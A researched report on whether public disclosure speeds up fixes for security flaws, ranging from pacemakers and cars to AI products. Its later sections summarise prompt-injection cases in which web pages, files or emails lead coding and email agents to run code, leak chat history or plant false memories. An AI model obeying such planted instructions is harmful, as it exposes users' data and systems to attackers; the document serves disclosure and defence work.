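St Jude Medical, which Abbott later bought, made pacemakers and defibrillators that communicate by radio. In April 2014 a firm it had hired delivered a security assessment of its defibrillators and related equipment. FDA's *Abbott (St Jude Medical Inc.)* (2017), a warning letter from the US medical device regulator, says the company failed to reflect the findings accurately in its risk ratings. It rated as acceptable risks that the assessors thought it hadn't adequately controlled. Like Fiat Chrysler, St Jude had received a private warning from its contractor more than two years before it released a fix for its home monitor.

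In August 2016 Muddy Waters, a short seller, which profits when a company's share price falls, published a report on security flaws in St Jude's products. St Jude disputed the claims and sued for defamation, according to The Washington Times (2017). But it also wrote an update for the bedside monitor that communicates with the implants, and fully released it on 9 January 2017, 137 days after the report. The FDA and the Department of Homeland Security published a warning about the monitor the same day (Mezher, 2017, *FDA, DHS Find Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities in St. Jude Heart Devices*). An update for 465,000 pacemakers followed in August 2017. Morris (2017) describes it as a voluntary recall, and RAPS, an association for regulatory professionals, calls it the FDA's first recall over cybersecurity.

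This is perhaps the best evidence here that publicity speeds up repairs, because the company did too little in response to a private assessment and then acted within months of a public one. But the FDA's letter doesn't show that the 2014 assessors found the same flaws as Muddy Waters, and their work covered defibrillators rather than pacemakers. The FDA was also already concerned about St Jude's defibrillator batteries, which could run down early and had led to a separate recall in October 2016, so the company had good reason to placate its regulator that autumn even without the Muddy Waters report.

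The FDA also criticised how St Jude produced the monitor update. The company released it without confirming that it had fully investigated the cause or finished checking that the change worked and did no harm. Publicity may have encouraged the company to rush, although the FDA's letter also describes poor procedures in years when the company was not under public scrutiny.

The pacemaker update wasn't meant to be rolled out quickly. Each patient had to visit a clinic for an update that took about three minutes, and ICS-CERT's *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017) warns that a failed update could, at worst, stop the device from working. An attacker needed considerable skill and had to be near the patient. Abbott's medical advisers therefore told doctors to discuss the update at the next regular appointment, and some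 patients could sensibly refuse it.

### Comparing the cases

In the table below, "none known" means there is no public sign of action. Times run from the first private warning unless the entry gives another starting point.

| Case | Maker named | Public demonstration | Remote attack | Easy update | Regulator acted | Time to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeep | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly: owner or dealer installs it | Recall | 18 months to release |
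| GM OnStar | No | Yes, disguised | Yes | Not at first | None known | Nearly 5 years |
| Prius and Escape | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear | None known | No fix known |
| GM phone app | Yes | Yes | Yes, but not driving | Yes | None known | Days |
| BMW | After the fix | No | Yes, but not driving | Yes | None known | About 6 months from discovery |
| Immobiliser chip | Yes | Partial talk in 2013 | Close range only | No | None known | Partial fix only |
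| St Jude pacemakers | Yes | Yes | Close range only | Clinic visit | Recall | 12 months from publication |

Publicity alone isn't enough to cause a recall, since the Prius and Escape flaws were widely publicised and neither car was recalled over them. It may not be necessary for a quick repair either, since BMW finished most of the work before ADAC published. But BMW, like Fiat Chrysler, had reason to expect publication. None of these cases shows a maker repairing cars quickly when it had no reason to expect that the flaw would become public.

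Ease of repair predicts the times in the table better than publicity does. GM needed days to change a server, and BMW needed months to reach cars that it could update remotely, while the immobiliser chip would have required new hardware. But ease isn't the whole explanation, because how easy a repair looks depends partly on how much the maker wants one. Fiat Chrysler was slow to offer owners of older Jeeps a change it was already making to new ones, and GM found a way to update cars that had seemed impossible to update.

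In both recalls, the public knew the maker's name and had seen or read about a demonstration, the attacker didn't have to touch the product, someone could have died, and software could reduce the danger. Every other case lacks at least one of these conditions. Most plausibly, publicity helps to bring about a recall when the other conditions already hold, but two recalls are too few to show which conditions are essential. Even in the closest pair, GM and the Jeep, the difference could have come from naming the maker, from having an update ready, or from five years in which the whole industry learned about hacking.

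The makers' other troubles could also explain much of the pattern. Fiat Chrysler was facing a penalty over its handling of earlier recalls, St Jude was dealing with faulty batteries, and GM was dealing with faulty ignition switches when it finally updated the Impala. A company in that position may agree to a recall, or hurry a repair, mainly to avoid another fight with its regulator.

These cases are also not a fair sample of private reports. GM updated its cars silently, and the full story came out only because a journalist pursued it. A private report that leads to a quiet repair within a month usually gets no press coverage, so the private reports that become famous tend to be the ones that went badly.

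## What measured comparisons show about publicity and repair speed

Studies of hundreds of flaws avoid part of the problem with famous cases, because they include flaws that were fixed quietly as well as scandals. But researchers can rarely choose at random which flaws become public, so a fair comparison is still hard.

The most direct evidence about makers is fairly old. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Arora, Krishnan and colleagues used records from CERT/CC and the security website SecurityFocus to measure how disclosure affects how quickly vendors, the companies or projects that produce the software, release patches. They found that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

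### Chances per day

The "momentary chance", which statisticians call a hazard, is the chance that a vendor releases a patch today, given that it hasn't released one yet. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a vendor has a 1% chance each day of patching a secret flaw, so the average wait is 100 days. If the flaw is public from the start and the daily chance is 2.5%, the average wait falls to 40 days. If the flaw becomes public on day 45, the average is about 62 days, because publication can't speed up patches that were released before then.

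A hazard model suits this question better than a comparison of averages, because many flaws are private for a while and then public, so putting each one in a single group would be misleading. The model compares the chance of a patch on private days with the chance on public days. It can also include flaws still unpatched when the study ended, by recording that the wait lasted at least that long. Leaving those flaws out would remove the slowest vendors from the data.

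Arora and colleagues also found that vendors responded faster to severe flaws, and that open-source vendors were faster than closed-source ones. Vendors were slower when someone other than CERT/CC disclosed the flaw. Perhaps vendors worry more about a notice from a well-known coordinator than a post by a stranger, but CERT/CC may also have picked flaws that vendors would have fixed quickly anyway.

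The main weakness is that people choose when to publish. If coordinators often wait until a patch is nearly ready, the estimate will be too high. But it could also be too low, because a vendor that expected CERT/CC to publish eventually was already under some pressure while the flaw was private. A comparison with real secrecy might show a larger effect. It's hard to say which bias is bigger.

The study also measured only when vendors released patches, not how complete the patches were or how many people installed them.

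### Why a vendor would hurry

Arora and colleagues explain the effect with a model in which the vendor chooses when to release a patch. Releasing it earlier makes development more expensive because engineers have to drop other work, while releasing it later increases customers' losses because attackers have longer to harm them. The vendor bears only a share of those losses, for example through lost sales. It picks the day that minimises its development cost plus that share.

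An invented example shows how this works. Let the development cost be 900/t, in thousands of dollars, so that a patch in 30 days costs $30,000 and a patch in 15 days costs $60,000. Let customers lose d thousand dollars a day until the release. The vendor's total cost is then:

900/t + s·d·t

If a vendor plans to release a patch on day t, waiting one more day saves it about 900/t² thousand dollars in development and costs it s·d thousand dollars in losses, where d is customers' daily loss in thousands of dollars and s is the share the vendor bears. The best day for the vendor is when these amounts are equal, which gives t = 30/√(s·d). If the vendor bears a tenth of the losses and customers lose $10,000 a day, the best day is day 30. If publication helps attackers and raises the daily loss to $40,000, the best day is day 15. If the vendor bears none of the losses, its costs keep falling the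 longer it waits, so it has no reason to patch.

The same formula covers some other situations. The last column shows everything customers lose before the release, including the part the vendor ends up bearing.

| Invented situation | Vendor's share | Daily loss | Best release day | Total customer loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The flaw stays private | 10% | $10,000 | 30 | $300,000 |
| Publication helps attackers | 10% | $40,000 | 15 | $600,000 |
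| Publicity makes customers blame the vendor | 40% | $10,000 | 15 | $150,000 |
| A researcher will publish on day 20 | 10% | $10,000, then $40,000 | 20 | $200,000 |
| The vendor bears no losses | 0% | Any | Never | No limit |

In this example, publication that helps attackers halves the repair time but quadruples customers' daily loss, so their total loss doubles. Publicity that only shifts blame to the vendor also halves the repair time, but it halves customers' total loss. This is one reason a demonstration that hides the method, as the Jeep drive did, could be better for customers than publishing the code.

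In the deadline row, the vendor would like to wait until day 30, but each further day from day 20 costs it four times as much, so it releases the patch on day 20. Publication then harms nobody because the patch is already out. A very short deadline wouldn't achieve more. If the researcher published on day 5, the vendor would still take until day 15, and customers would be exposed to better-informed attackers for ten days.

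These results depend on an invented cost curve. A vendor that has merely neglected a cheap repair might release it the day after publication, and then even full disclosure could reduce the total loss. The vendor in the model is also a single decision-maker that weighs costs carefully, whereas in the St Jude and Fiat Chrysler cases the companies seem to have misjudged or played down the risk for years.

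Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues (2012), in *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities*, built a similar statistical model and found that vendors patch faster when they face legislative pressure. This gives some independent support to the idea that the vendor's share of the losses matters, because a law can raise that share without giving attackers any information. The study also found that vendors were quicker to patch flaws that let attackers read or alter data than flaws that let them knock a system offline.

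### A reanalysis that may have its sign reversed

Derek Jones (2016), in *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?*, reanalysed data that Arora and colleagues had made available. Jones describes the data as coming from the US National Vulnerability Database for 2001 to 2003. The original study's main results used records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, so he probably used the second dataset, which the researchers had used to check those results.

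Jones's raw curves contradict the original finding, because publicised flaws stayed unpatched for longer than private ones. He suggests that people tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately and that vendors fix dangerous flaws first. Severity would then explain why privately reported flaws seemed to be patched faster. He therefore adjusted for severity, year, vendor size and whether the software was open source. He concludes that, after adjustment, patches for privately disclosed flaws took about 35% longer on average, which would reverse the raw result and support the view that publicity speeds repair.

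But his own output seems to show the opposite. Jones used a Cox hazard model, in which a positive coefficient means that a patch comes sooner. In his table, severe flaws and open-source software have positive coefficients and small vendors have a negative one, which makes sense if positive means sooner. The combined figure for private disclosure is also positive, about 0.3. That should mean that private flaws had about a 35% higher daily chance of being patched, not that their patches took 35% longer.

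The pattern also changes from year to year. For a flaw of average severity, Jones's coefficients imply that the daily chance of a patch under private disclosure was about 2.8 times the chance under public disclosure in 2001, 1.4 times in 2002 and 0.7 times in 2003. By this measure, publicity is associated with faster patches only in 2003, so the reanalysis does not support a general claim that publicity speeds up patching once severity is taken into account.

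Jones's analysis is also too weak to count as a refutation. He calls the model "very poor" because its R² is 0.148, which roughly means that it leaves most of the variation in patch times unexplained. A later version has an R² of 0.231 and changes his figure from 35% to 63%. The database may also make private disclosure look more effective than it is. If a vendor learns of a flaw privately and never fixes it, the flaw may never become public, so the database probably omits the worst cases.

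The original "two and a half times" result is therefore less secure than it sounds. Arora and colleagues say their second dataset gave consistent results, but the apparent effect in that dataset seems to depend a good deal on the choice of model.

### When the attack code comes out first

A more recent study seems to contradict Arora and colleagues. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* reports that publishing working attack code (an exploit) before a patch exists "does not create a sense of urgency among companies to fix the problem". The claim is based on 473 flaws that were added to the public catalogue in 2019 and that attackers had used by mid-2020.

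Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 6* compares how quickly attackers used the flaws with how quickly hundreds of organisations repaired their own machines. Most of these organisations did not make the products they were repairing, so they are more like Jeep owners than like Fiat Chrysler. The results therefore show how quickly users installed patches. Publicity could slow installation or leave it unchanged even while it made vendors release patches sooner.

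The follow-up, Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction Volume 7*, goes beyond its evidence in the same way. For the report, analysts at Cyentia examined records from nearly 500 organisations, covering flaws published from 2017 to 2020.

| Speed of repair within organisations | Exploit code before patch | Patch before exploit code |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to repair | 63 days | 53 days |
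| Time to repair half of the cases | 112 days | 97 days |

Kenna Security concludes from this comparison that there is little merit in the argument that early exploit code "promotes quicker patch release". But the figures do not show how long vendors took to release patches.

Even as evidence about installation, the ten-day difference is hard to interpret. The analysts counted days from when the flaw entered the public catalogue, which can be before a patch exists. If patches in the exploit-first group came out later, that group would look slower even if every organisation installed each patch immediately. Vendors had patches ready by the catalogue date for over 80% of the 473 flaws in the earlier study, so a modest number of late patches could produce a gap of this size.

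The evidence that early code helps attackers is stronger. In the 2019 sample, exploitation began an average of 47 days earlier when the code came out before the patch. In the larger follow-up, the shift was 98 days, though Kenna Security cautions against reading much into the increase, because the gap grows with the length of the observation period. Published code can help defenders write detection rules, so the analysts checked whether defenders were just noticing attacks sooner. They found that the rules appeared more slowly when the code came first. Still, some of the code may have been published early because attackers were already using the flaw. Kenna Security commissioned the work and sells software for deciding which flaws to patch first, so it has an interest in how customers see the danger.

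Attack code is also an unusually risky form of publicity. The Jeep researchers withheld theirs when they showed the car to a reporter, so these comparisons don't show whether a similar demonstration would have made owners fix flaws faster or slower.

The biggest differences in the follow-up are between products and have little to do with the order of publication. Organisations took about 22 days to reach a given stage of repair for Google and Microsoft products and about 900 days for Linux and SAP software. The ten-day effect is small by comparison. As with the cars, how easily a repair reaches the product seems to matter more than how much publicity the flaw gets.

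### A private email to shipping companies

There would be less need for publicity if private reports worked well, but a study of French shipping raises doubts about one kind of private report. In *Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector*, Vallet and Monnier (2026) examined the internet-facing systems of 129 ports, shipowners and related organisations in March 2026. They found problems such as databases open to the internet and servers running software with known flaws. They emailed individual reports for 43 of the domains and checked again in November.

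A single private email reporting the problems made no measurable difference to whether organisations fixed them. Organisations that had received a report had fixed 23 of the 44 serious problems that could be rechecked (52%), and the others had fixed 19 of 35 (54%). Excluding certificates close to expiring, which often renew automatically, the figures were 50% and 47%.

Private reports may still have an effect. With so few problems in each group, a rough calculation gives a 95% range from about 24 percentage points worse to 20 points better for the group that received the email. The true range is wider, because several problems can belong to the same organisation. Vallet and Monnier say they can't exclude a modest effect, and they cite an earlier campaign, after the Heartbleed flaw, in which operators who received a notice patched faster than a control group.

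The groups also differed from the start. The 39 domains with a report had 44 serious problems in total, while the 84 without one had 35. Organisations with many serious problems may be slower at repairs, which could hide a benefit from the emailed reports. The records of sent emails may also be incomplete, so some organisations in the comparison group could have received a report.

The study compares sending a private report with sending none, so it can't show what publicity would have done. The trade newspaper *Le marin* published a summary of the study in April, but organisations in both groups could have read it. The recipients were also operators with their own systems to repair. A small ferry company that receives an unexpected email may lack the security team and deadline that a software vendor has when it receives a report from Project Zero.

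### Programming tools and language models

Two older comparisons involve AI products. Both predate today's AI agents, so they are history rather than evidence about how current developers behave.

In 2021 researchers at Cambridge found two closely related flaws. Trojan Source let someone write code that looked harmless to a human reviewer but did something else when run. Bad Characters let someone write text that looked normal to a reader but misled language models, causing wrong translations or letting hate speech past a filter. *Talking Trojan* (Boucher and Anderson, 2022) compares how the makers of the affected products responded. *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains* (Boucher, 2024) gives a fuller account that covers a longer period.

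The researchers ran a 99-day coordinated disclosure for the flaw in programming tools. They first told 13 companies and open-source projects, and the number rose to 19 after CERT/CC joined. Many firms were not eager to listen. Contractors who screen incoming reports quickly closed many of them as harmless, and the researchers often made progress only by asking for a full-time employee or writing to someone they already knew. They noticed a clear increase in attention once they had catalogue numbers for the flaw, although such numbers are easy to get.

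When they published on 1 November 2021, the makers of many products released defences at about the same time, including three major code-hosting sites (GitHub among them), four code editors and the team behind the programming language Rust. Boucher believes the countdown to publication pushes firms to repair their software. The timing fits his view, but makers who had agreed to a common date would also have held back finished patches until that day.

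Publication also reached people whom the private reports had missed. The team behind another language, Julia, was not on the private list and fixed the problem after the announcement. The example is small but unusually clear, because a private warning from the researchers can't explain the fix.

Other makers did nothing despite the same publicity. Oracle, which maintains Java, closed the report as "Not a Bug" because it considered reviewing code a job for other tools. Several of the repairs were partial. GitHub began to warn users about the main form of the attack, but appears to have added no defence against two related forms. Publicity gave makers a reason to respond, but they could still decide whether the flaw was their responsibility and how much of it to fix.

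The makers of language models did much less. More than two years after the researchers contacted them, almost nothing had changed, except that Google Translate seemed to resist some but not all versions of the attack.

The programming flaw got far more press coverage, which may explain the difference, but the researchers also handled the two flaws differently. They ran a long campaign for the programming tools, with a shared deadline and help from CERT/CC, but only notified contacts at the companies that made the language models. They had assumed that bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, wouldn't accept reports about language models. Five of the programming-tool makers paid bounties, worth $11,232 in total. Any of these differences could have affected the response.

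Boucher offers several other explanations. Retraining a large model takes time and money, data scientists in those years weren't used to shipping urgent patches as operating-system developers are, and security teams and language-model teams could each expect the other to act. The need for retraining can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers had proposed defences that clean up text before it reaches the model and require no retraining. The more convincing explanation is that nobody at these companies clearly had the job of fixing such a flaw.

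The case at least shows that making a flaw public isn't always enough. The researchers published the language-model attack in a paper at a leading security conference, so the companies could hardly claim it was secret. But the paper didn't have a large audience, and there was no deadline for a response.

### Named and unnamed face-analysis companies

The other AI comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of naming a company. In the Gender Shades study, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial services that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The services made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. Outsiders found and publicised this defect, but it isn't a security flaw, because it occurs without anyone attacking the service. The study named Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, the Chinese company behind Face++.

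*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) tested the services again in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos. All three companies named in the original study had released new versions within seven months, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points since May 2017. Amazon and Kairos, which the original study hadn't named, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group.

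The 2018 results compare named companies with unnamed ones, a comparison missing from the car cases. They show that the unnamed companies, Amazon and Kairos, performed worse, but not that they had improved less, because nobody had tested them in May 2017. If Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women had been 50% at that time, it would have improved by almost 19 points without being named, which is within the range of the named companies. If the rate was 31% all along, the case for naming is much stronger.

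The unnamed companies aren't an ideal comparison group for other reasons too. Raji and Buolamwini included Kairos because it had engaged publicly with the original study, so the publicity had clearly reached it. They chose Amazon after news that police were using its technology, which put it under a different kind of public pressure. Kairos was also a small private firm, whereas the original study covered major providers.

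The named companies still improved substantially. Microsoft cut the gap between its best and worst results from 20.8 points to 1.5. All three companies made their largest gains for the group in the headlines, which seems unlikely to be a coincidence, and IBM and Microsoft both referred to the study when they announced their updates. Competition is one plausible reason, because when a study names several rivals and one improves, the others risk looking worse.

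The seven months are counted from 19 December 2017, when the researchers privately sent the companies the paper, which did not name them, rather than from the first major newspaper article on 9 February 2018. IBM released its new version 66 days after the private notice and two weeks after the article. It had probably begun the work before the article appeared, perhaps because it knew that publication was coming. Microsoft took 189 days, announcing its improvements more than four months after the article. *Microsoft Improves Biased Facial Recognition Technology* (Corbett and Vanian, 2018) reported the announcement the next day.

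A company's own account of its repair may also be too generous. IBM reported an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, but the August 2018 retest found 17%. IBM had counted only the answers in which its system was at least 99% confident, while the researchers had counted every answer. Anyone relying on IBM's figure would have concluded that the flaw was almost completely fixed.

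The effects of private notice and bad publicity are also hard to separate, because the named companies received both, while Amazon and Kairos received neither directly from the original researchers. This would still be hard even if the earlier error rates for Amazon and Kairos were known. Separating the effects would have required at least one company that received the private notice but no bad publicity.

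## How AI developers have responded to reported flaws

Researchers who find flaws in AI products often publish a timeline showing when they told the developer, any reply they got and when any fix was made. These timelines record what happened between the private report and publication, two events that the face-analysis comparison couldn't separate. Most of the useful timelines date from 2025 and 2026. The finders wrote nearly all of them, so they usually give only one side of the exchange. But dates are harder to slant than opinions, and in at least one case the developer has published matching dates.

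### Where a report can go

Private reporting works only if vendors have a way to receive reports. Piao and colleagues looked for a reporting channel at each of the 264 AI vendors in their sample and found none, not even a security email address, at 96 of them (36%). Only 8% of the companies that build the underlying models lacked a channel. Across the whole sample, about 40% of vendors ran a bug bounty programme, 16% had a reporting policy but paid nothing, and the remaining 8% gave only a contact address.

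A vendor that has a reporting channel won't necessarily treat an AI flaw as a security problem. Only 48 vendors mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Fourteen policies mentioned prompt injection, and ten of those (71%) accepted reports of it. Eleven mentioned jailbreaks, and three of those (27%) accepted reports of them. Ten vendors are about 4% of the full sample, and three are about 1%. If two of the eight vendors that excluded jailbreaks had accepted them, the 27% would have been 45%. The gap between the two kinds of flaw is probably real, since it fits the reasons that vendors give, but the sample is too small to measure it reliably.

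Most vendors with a channel for reporting security flaws did not say whether it covered AI flaws, so they may or may not accept such reports. Cursor, which makes a popular AI code editor, had no policy on AI flaws but still patched a prompt injection vulnerability that let an attacker run code.

Vendors that exclude jailbreaks from their bounty programmes tend to argue that jailbreaks don't harm anyone other than the user. Google says that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session" and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible. OpenAI offered a separate, unpaid channel for reporting problems with a model's behaviour. Anthropic, by contrast, expanded its bounty programme to cover attacks on its models' safeguards. These policies date from August 2025 or earlier, and vendors were revising them often.

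Policies that mention AI flaws are also more likely to commit the vendor to a response time (about 65% do, compared with 31% of other policies). But the commitment is usually to answer the researcher, which a vendor can do promptly by rejecting the report. Timelines from people who found flaws mostly cover prompt injections and more conventional flaws, probably in part because developers often don't open a case for a jailbreak.

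### The same report to many developers

Companies' own choices are easier to see when one researcher reports the same flaw to many of them at about the same time, because differences in severity and timing matter less. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) describes one such flaw. Chatbots send their answers in small encrypted pieces, and someone watching the connection could often guess the topic of a conversation without decrypting it. That could endanger a user who asks about a banned political movement, for example. Because the attacker only observes traffic, the flaw is neither a jailbreak nor a prompt injection.

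The researchers began notifying providers in June 2025 and held back their paper until November. In response, OpenAI and xAI made changes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined to act, and several never replied despite repeated messages. All of them knew the same paper was coming, so the prospect of publication wasn't enough to make every provider act.

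It's hard to calculate what share of the notified companies acted. McDonald and Bar Or say they notified 28 providers, but their test results cover 28 models from only 11 hosts, so 28 may be the number of models. The four companies named as having acted would be 14% of 28 providers or 36% of 11. The paper also doesn't identify the companies that refused. Some may have had a fair reason to refuse, because the attack worked much less well on models hosted by Amazon and Google than on most others. Microsoft isn't an independent example, since both researchers work there and its security team helped notify the other companies.

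The changes reduced the risk but did not remove it. On one model hosted by Microsoft, a score for how well an eavesdropper could pick out a chosen topic fell from 97.5% to 92.9% because of the change. McDonald and Bar Or judge that the attack is probably no longer practical with current methods, even though the drop looks small.

The results were worse for AI agents that read and send email. In *Your Mailbox Is Mine*, Wu, Nan and colleagues report that a hostile message could take over all 63 of the applications they tested, for instance to send private mail to a stranger. They told the makers of all 63 applications and of four frameworks, the toolkits that programmers use to build agents. All four framework makers acknowledged the problem, but only 18 of the application makers (29%) did. The flaws were still open when the study came out, even though the researchers' prototype safeguard had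 blocked all 480 of their test attacks.

The study doesn't give the date of each notice, so some vendors may have had little time to fix the flaws. The reports led to 16 entries in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws, but the flaws remained even after this acknowledgement.

Wu and colleagues withheld the vendors' names and the CVE numbers so that attackers couldn't look up which products to target. This was sensible, but as a result customers don't know which products to avoid, and no vendor has been publicly embarrassed. The university researchers who hid the make of their Chevrolet Impala made a similar choice, and GM took nearly five years to fix the flaws. If the email flaws go unfixed for as long, it will be hard to tell whether naming the vendors would have helped.

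### A report a day

In August 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published nearly one report a day about flaws in AI products, naming their makers. Most of the products were coding agents, which write and run code on a programmer's behalf, and nearly all of the flaws involved prompt injection. In his announcement of the series, Embrace The Red's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025), Rehberger wrote that many makers had already fixed the flaws, and that one aim was to expose unresponsive makers to "encourage accountability and timely action".

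Embrace The Red's *Wrap Up* lists 29 posts, 27 of which each cover a single product. For at least nine of the 27, the maker had fixed the flaw by the day of the post. For at least six, the maker had not yet fixed it that day, though OpenAI is known to have fixed one of these later. These are minimum counts, so they don't show what share of all the flaws the makers fixed.

Among these fifteen cases, no company had both an early fix and an open flaw. The nine early fixes were three in the coding agent Amp, four in Amazon's products, one in Anthropic's Claude Code and one in GitHub Copilot. The six open flaws were three in Cognition's agent Devin, two in OpenAI's products and one in Google's coding agent Jules. Because the outcomes cluster this way, the cases are closer to seven observations, one per company, than to fifteen. They suggest that a company's habits mattered more than the publication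 date, which was much the same for all of them.

Some fixes came within two weeks. In his December slides, *Agentic ProbLLMs*, Rehberger (2025) says he told Anthropic about the Claude Code flaw on 26 May and Anthropic reported a fix 11 days later, on 6 June. He published the flaw on 11 August. Amazon took 12 days to fix a flaw in its coding assistant, Amazon Q Developer. Microsoft released the fix for GitHub Copilot with its monthly updates on 12 August, the same day Rehberger's post appeared. Two other researchers had also reported that flaw, so Microsoft would have had reason to act without him.

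Amazon was much slower to tell its customers. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), a security bulletin from Amazon's cloud division, dates the fixes for four of Rehberger's reports to 17 July, 29 July and 1 August, all before he wrote about them. AWS published the bulletin on 7 October, 82 days after the first of those fixes. AWS begins the bulletin by saying that it is aware of the blog posts, which suggests that they prompted it.

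The notice mattered because customers had to restart or upgrade the software to get the protection. As with Fiat Chrysler's quiet July update, the fix existed before the publicity, though the publicity may have helped to get it installed. Amazon issued no CVE, so a customer who relied on the public catalogue would have missed the flaws.

Amazon's fix for a flaw in Kiro, another of its coding tools, was also only partial. The flaw let hidden instructions run code whether or not the user had chosen to supervise the agent, but the new version asks for confirmation only in supervised mode.

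Cognition's case shows that a reporting channel can achieve little. Cognition's *Report a Security Vulnerability* (2025), last updated in January of that year, invites researchers to email the company. Rehberger reported flaws in Devin on 6 April, and Cognition acknowledged them within days. According to Embrace The Red's *I Spent $500 To Test Devin AI For Prompt Injection* (2025), the company then didn't answer his questions about a fix or about coordinating publication for more than 120 days. He published three posts about Devin on consecutive days in August. Outsiders can't tell whether Cognition was working on a fix during that time, but a researcher who hears nothing for four months has little reason to keep delaying publication.

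The Google case lasted longer. Google's Gemini models followed instructions written in characters invisible on the screen. Rehberger reported this to Google in February 2024, and Google accepted it as a valid bug. In May 2025 he reported that the problem also affected Jules, which runs on Gemini. He shared his drafts with Google at its request, and a week later, on 15 August 2025, Embrace The Red published *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection*. Almost eighteen months had passed since the original report. As far as he could tell, Google had done nothing about the weakness in either the models or the service other developers use to access them.

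Publication didn't change that, at least for the rest of the year. Rehberger says in his December slides that Google still hadn't dealt with the weakness at either level, and he lists the newer Gemini 3 among the affected models. By then Google had known about the weakness for 22 months, including the four months after publication. It may have added protections to individual products, but every new product built on the models could inherit the same weakness.

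The fix that came after publication was for a ChatGPT flaw that let a malicious web page or document send a user's past conversations to an outsider. Rehberger had reported the underlying weakness in October 2024. Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* says that OpenAI hadn't answered several requests for updates in the month before he published on 1 August 2025. He left out the exact text of the attack. By late December, his slides recorded that the route he had demonstrated no longer worked.

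OpenAI left the flaw open for about ten months after a private report, then fixed it within five months of Rehberger's post. Publicity may have sped up the fix, but Rehberger had noticed relevant changes to the feature before he published, so OpenAI may already have been working on it. OpenAI had fixed earlier cases but not the whole class of flaw, and Rehberger says that the root cause, which he had reported more than two years earlier, kept coming back.

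Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, reviewed the posts halfway through the month. In *The Summer of Johann* (2025), he called the number of flaws that makers had not fixed after 90 or 120 days "alarming". He suspected that fixing most of them would have made the products much less useful.

### When the same company gives different answers

The same developer sometimes fixes one flaw in days and dismisses another, so company habits can't fully explain these differences. How the developer classifies the report seems to matter a great deal.

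In May 2024 Rehberger told OpenAI that a prompt injection could plant false memories in ChatGPT that would persist into later conversations. According to *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* (Rehberger, 2024), OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue rather than a security one. In June he sent a working demonstration in which the planted memory kept leaking what the user typed. OpenAI fixed the flaw in September, and Rehberger described it at a conference on 20 September.

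The private demonstration may well have changed OpenAI's mind, whereas the Jeep researchers believed that they had to alarm the public before carmakers would listen. A convincing private demonstration may sometimes be enough. However, OpenAI fixed only the route by which the data leaked, and Rehberger reported new ways around that protection the following month.

In June 2025 he told OpenAI that the suggested list of permitted websites for Codex, its coding agent, was too broad. OpenAI closed the report as "Not Applicable" the same day, according to Embrace The Red's *Turning ChatGPT Codex Into A ZombAI Agent*. OpenAI responded differently a year later, when another researcher reported a Codex flaw that let a malicious page or file run code on the user's computer. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex External Control of System or Configuration Setting* (2026) dates the report to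 2 June 2026 and the coordinated announcement to 10 September, 100 days later. By then OpenAI had issued an update, and the flaw had a CVE number.

OpenAI may have become more receptive over that year, but the two reports also described different kinds of problem. The 2025 report criticised a default setting that users could change. The 2026 report described a flaw in how a program handled its settings files, which any security team would recognise as its responsibility. Piao and colleagues found a similar pattern in written policies. Vendors accepted 91% of the AI flaws that they defined by a familiar security failure, such as access to another customer's data.

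Anthropic also responded in both ways. It fixed the Claude Code flaw in 11 days. But when Rehberger showed that a web page could get Claude to download and run malicious software while operating a computer, Anthropic closed the report as "Informative", on the grounds that its documentation already warned of the risk. Anthropic had told people about the danger, which Fiat Chrysler did not do in its first announcement, but a warning leaves the flaw in place and makes customers responsible for protecting themselves.

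Google handled several private reports quickly while the invisible-text problem stayed open. On 4 April 2025, the security company Tenable (2025) told Google about a flaw that could leak personal details from Gemini's memory. Google classified it as an "Abuse Risk" the next day and paid a bounty on 10 April. It also withdrew the vulnerable version of the model. Twelve days after its first report, Tenable reported a related flaw in Gemini's web browsing. According to Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool*, Google now blocks that kind of leak. CyberScoop writes that Google also fixed a prompt injection in Gemini CLI, its command-line coding tool, after the security company Aikido reported it privately.

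Unlike a carmaker, a developer that hosts its own AI model can withdraw it and return every user to an older version, much as Sprint blocked access to every Jeep at once.

OpenAI was slower to fix flaws that Tenable reported. Tenable published seven ChatGPT flaws in November 2025, and The Hacker News (2025) reported that OpenAI had addressed some of them. One flaw let an outsider read or alter ChatGPT's memories. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* says that Tenable first tried to contact OpenAI about it on 23 December 2024 and that OpenAI has yet to deploy a solution.

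Smaller companies can also be quick, though not with every report. The security firm AimLabs reported a flaw in Cursor on 7 July 2025, and CyberScoop says that Cursor patched it the next day, before AimLabs published. But in July 2026 another firm, Mindgard, released the full details of a different Cursor flaw because it hadn't received an adequate answer. Mindgard's *Cursor 0day* calls the lack of a response the most confusing part of the affair, and advises people to open untrusted projects only in an isolated environment until Cursor releases a patch.

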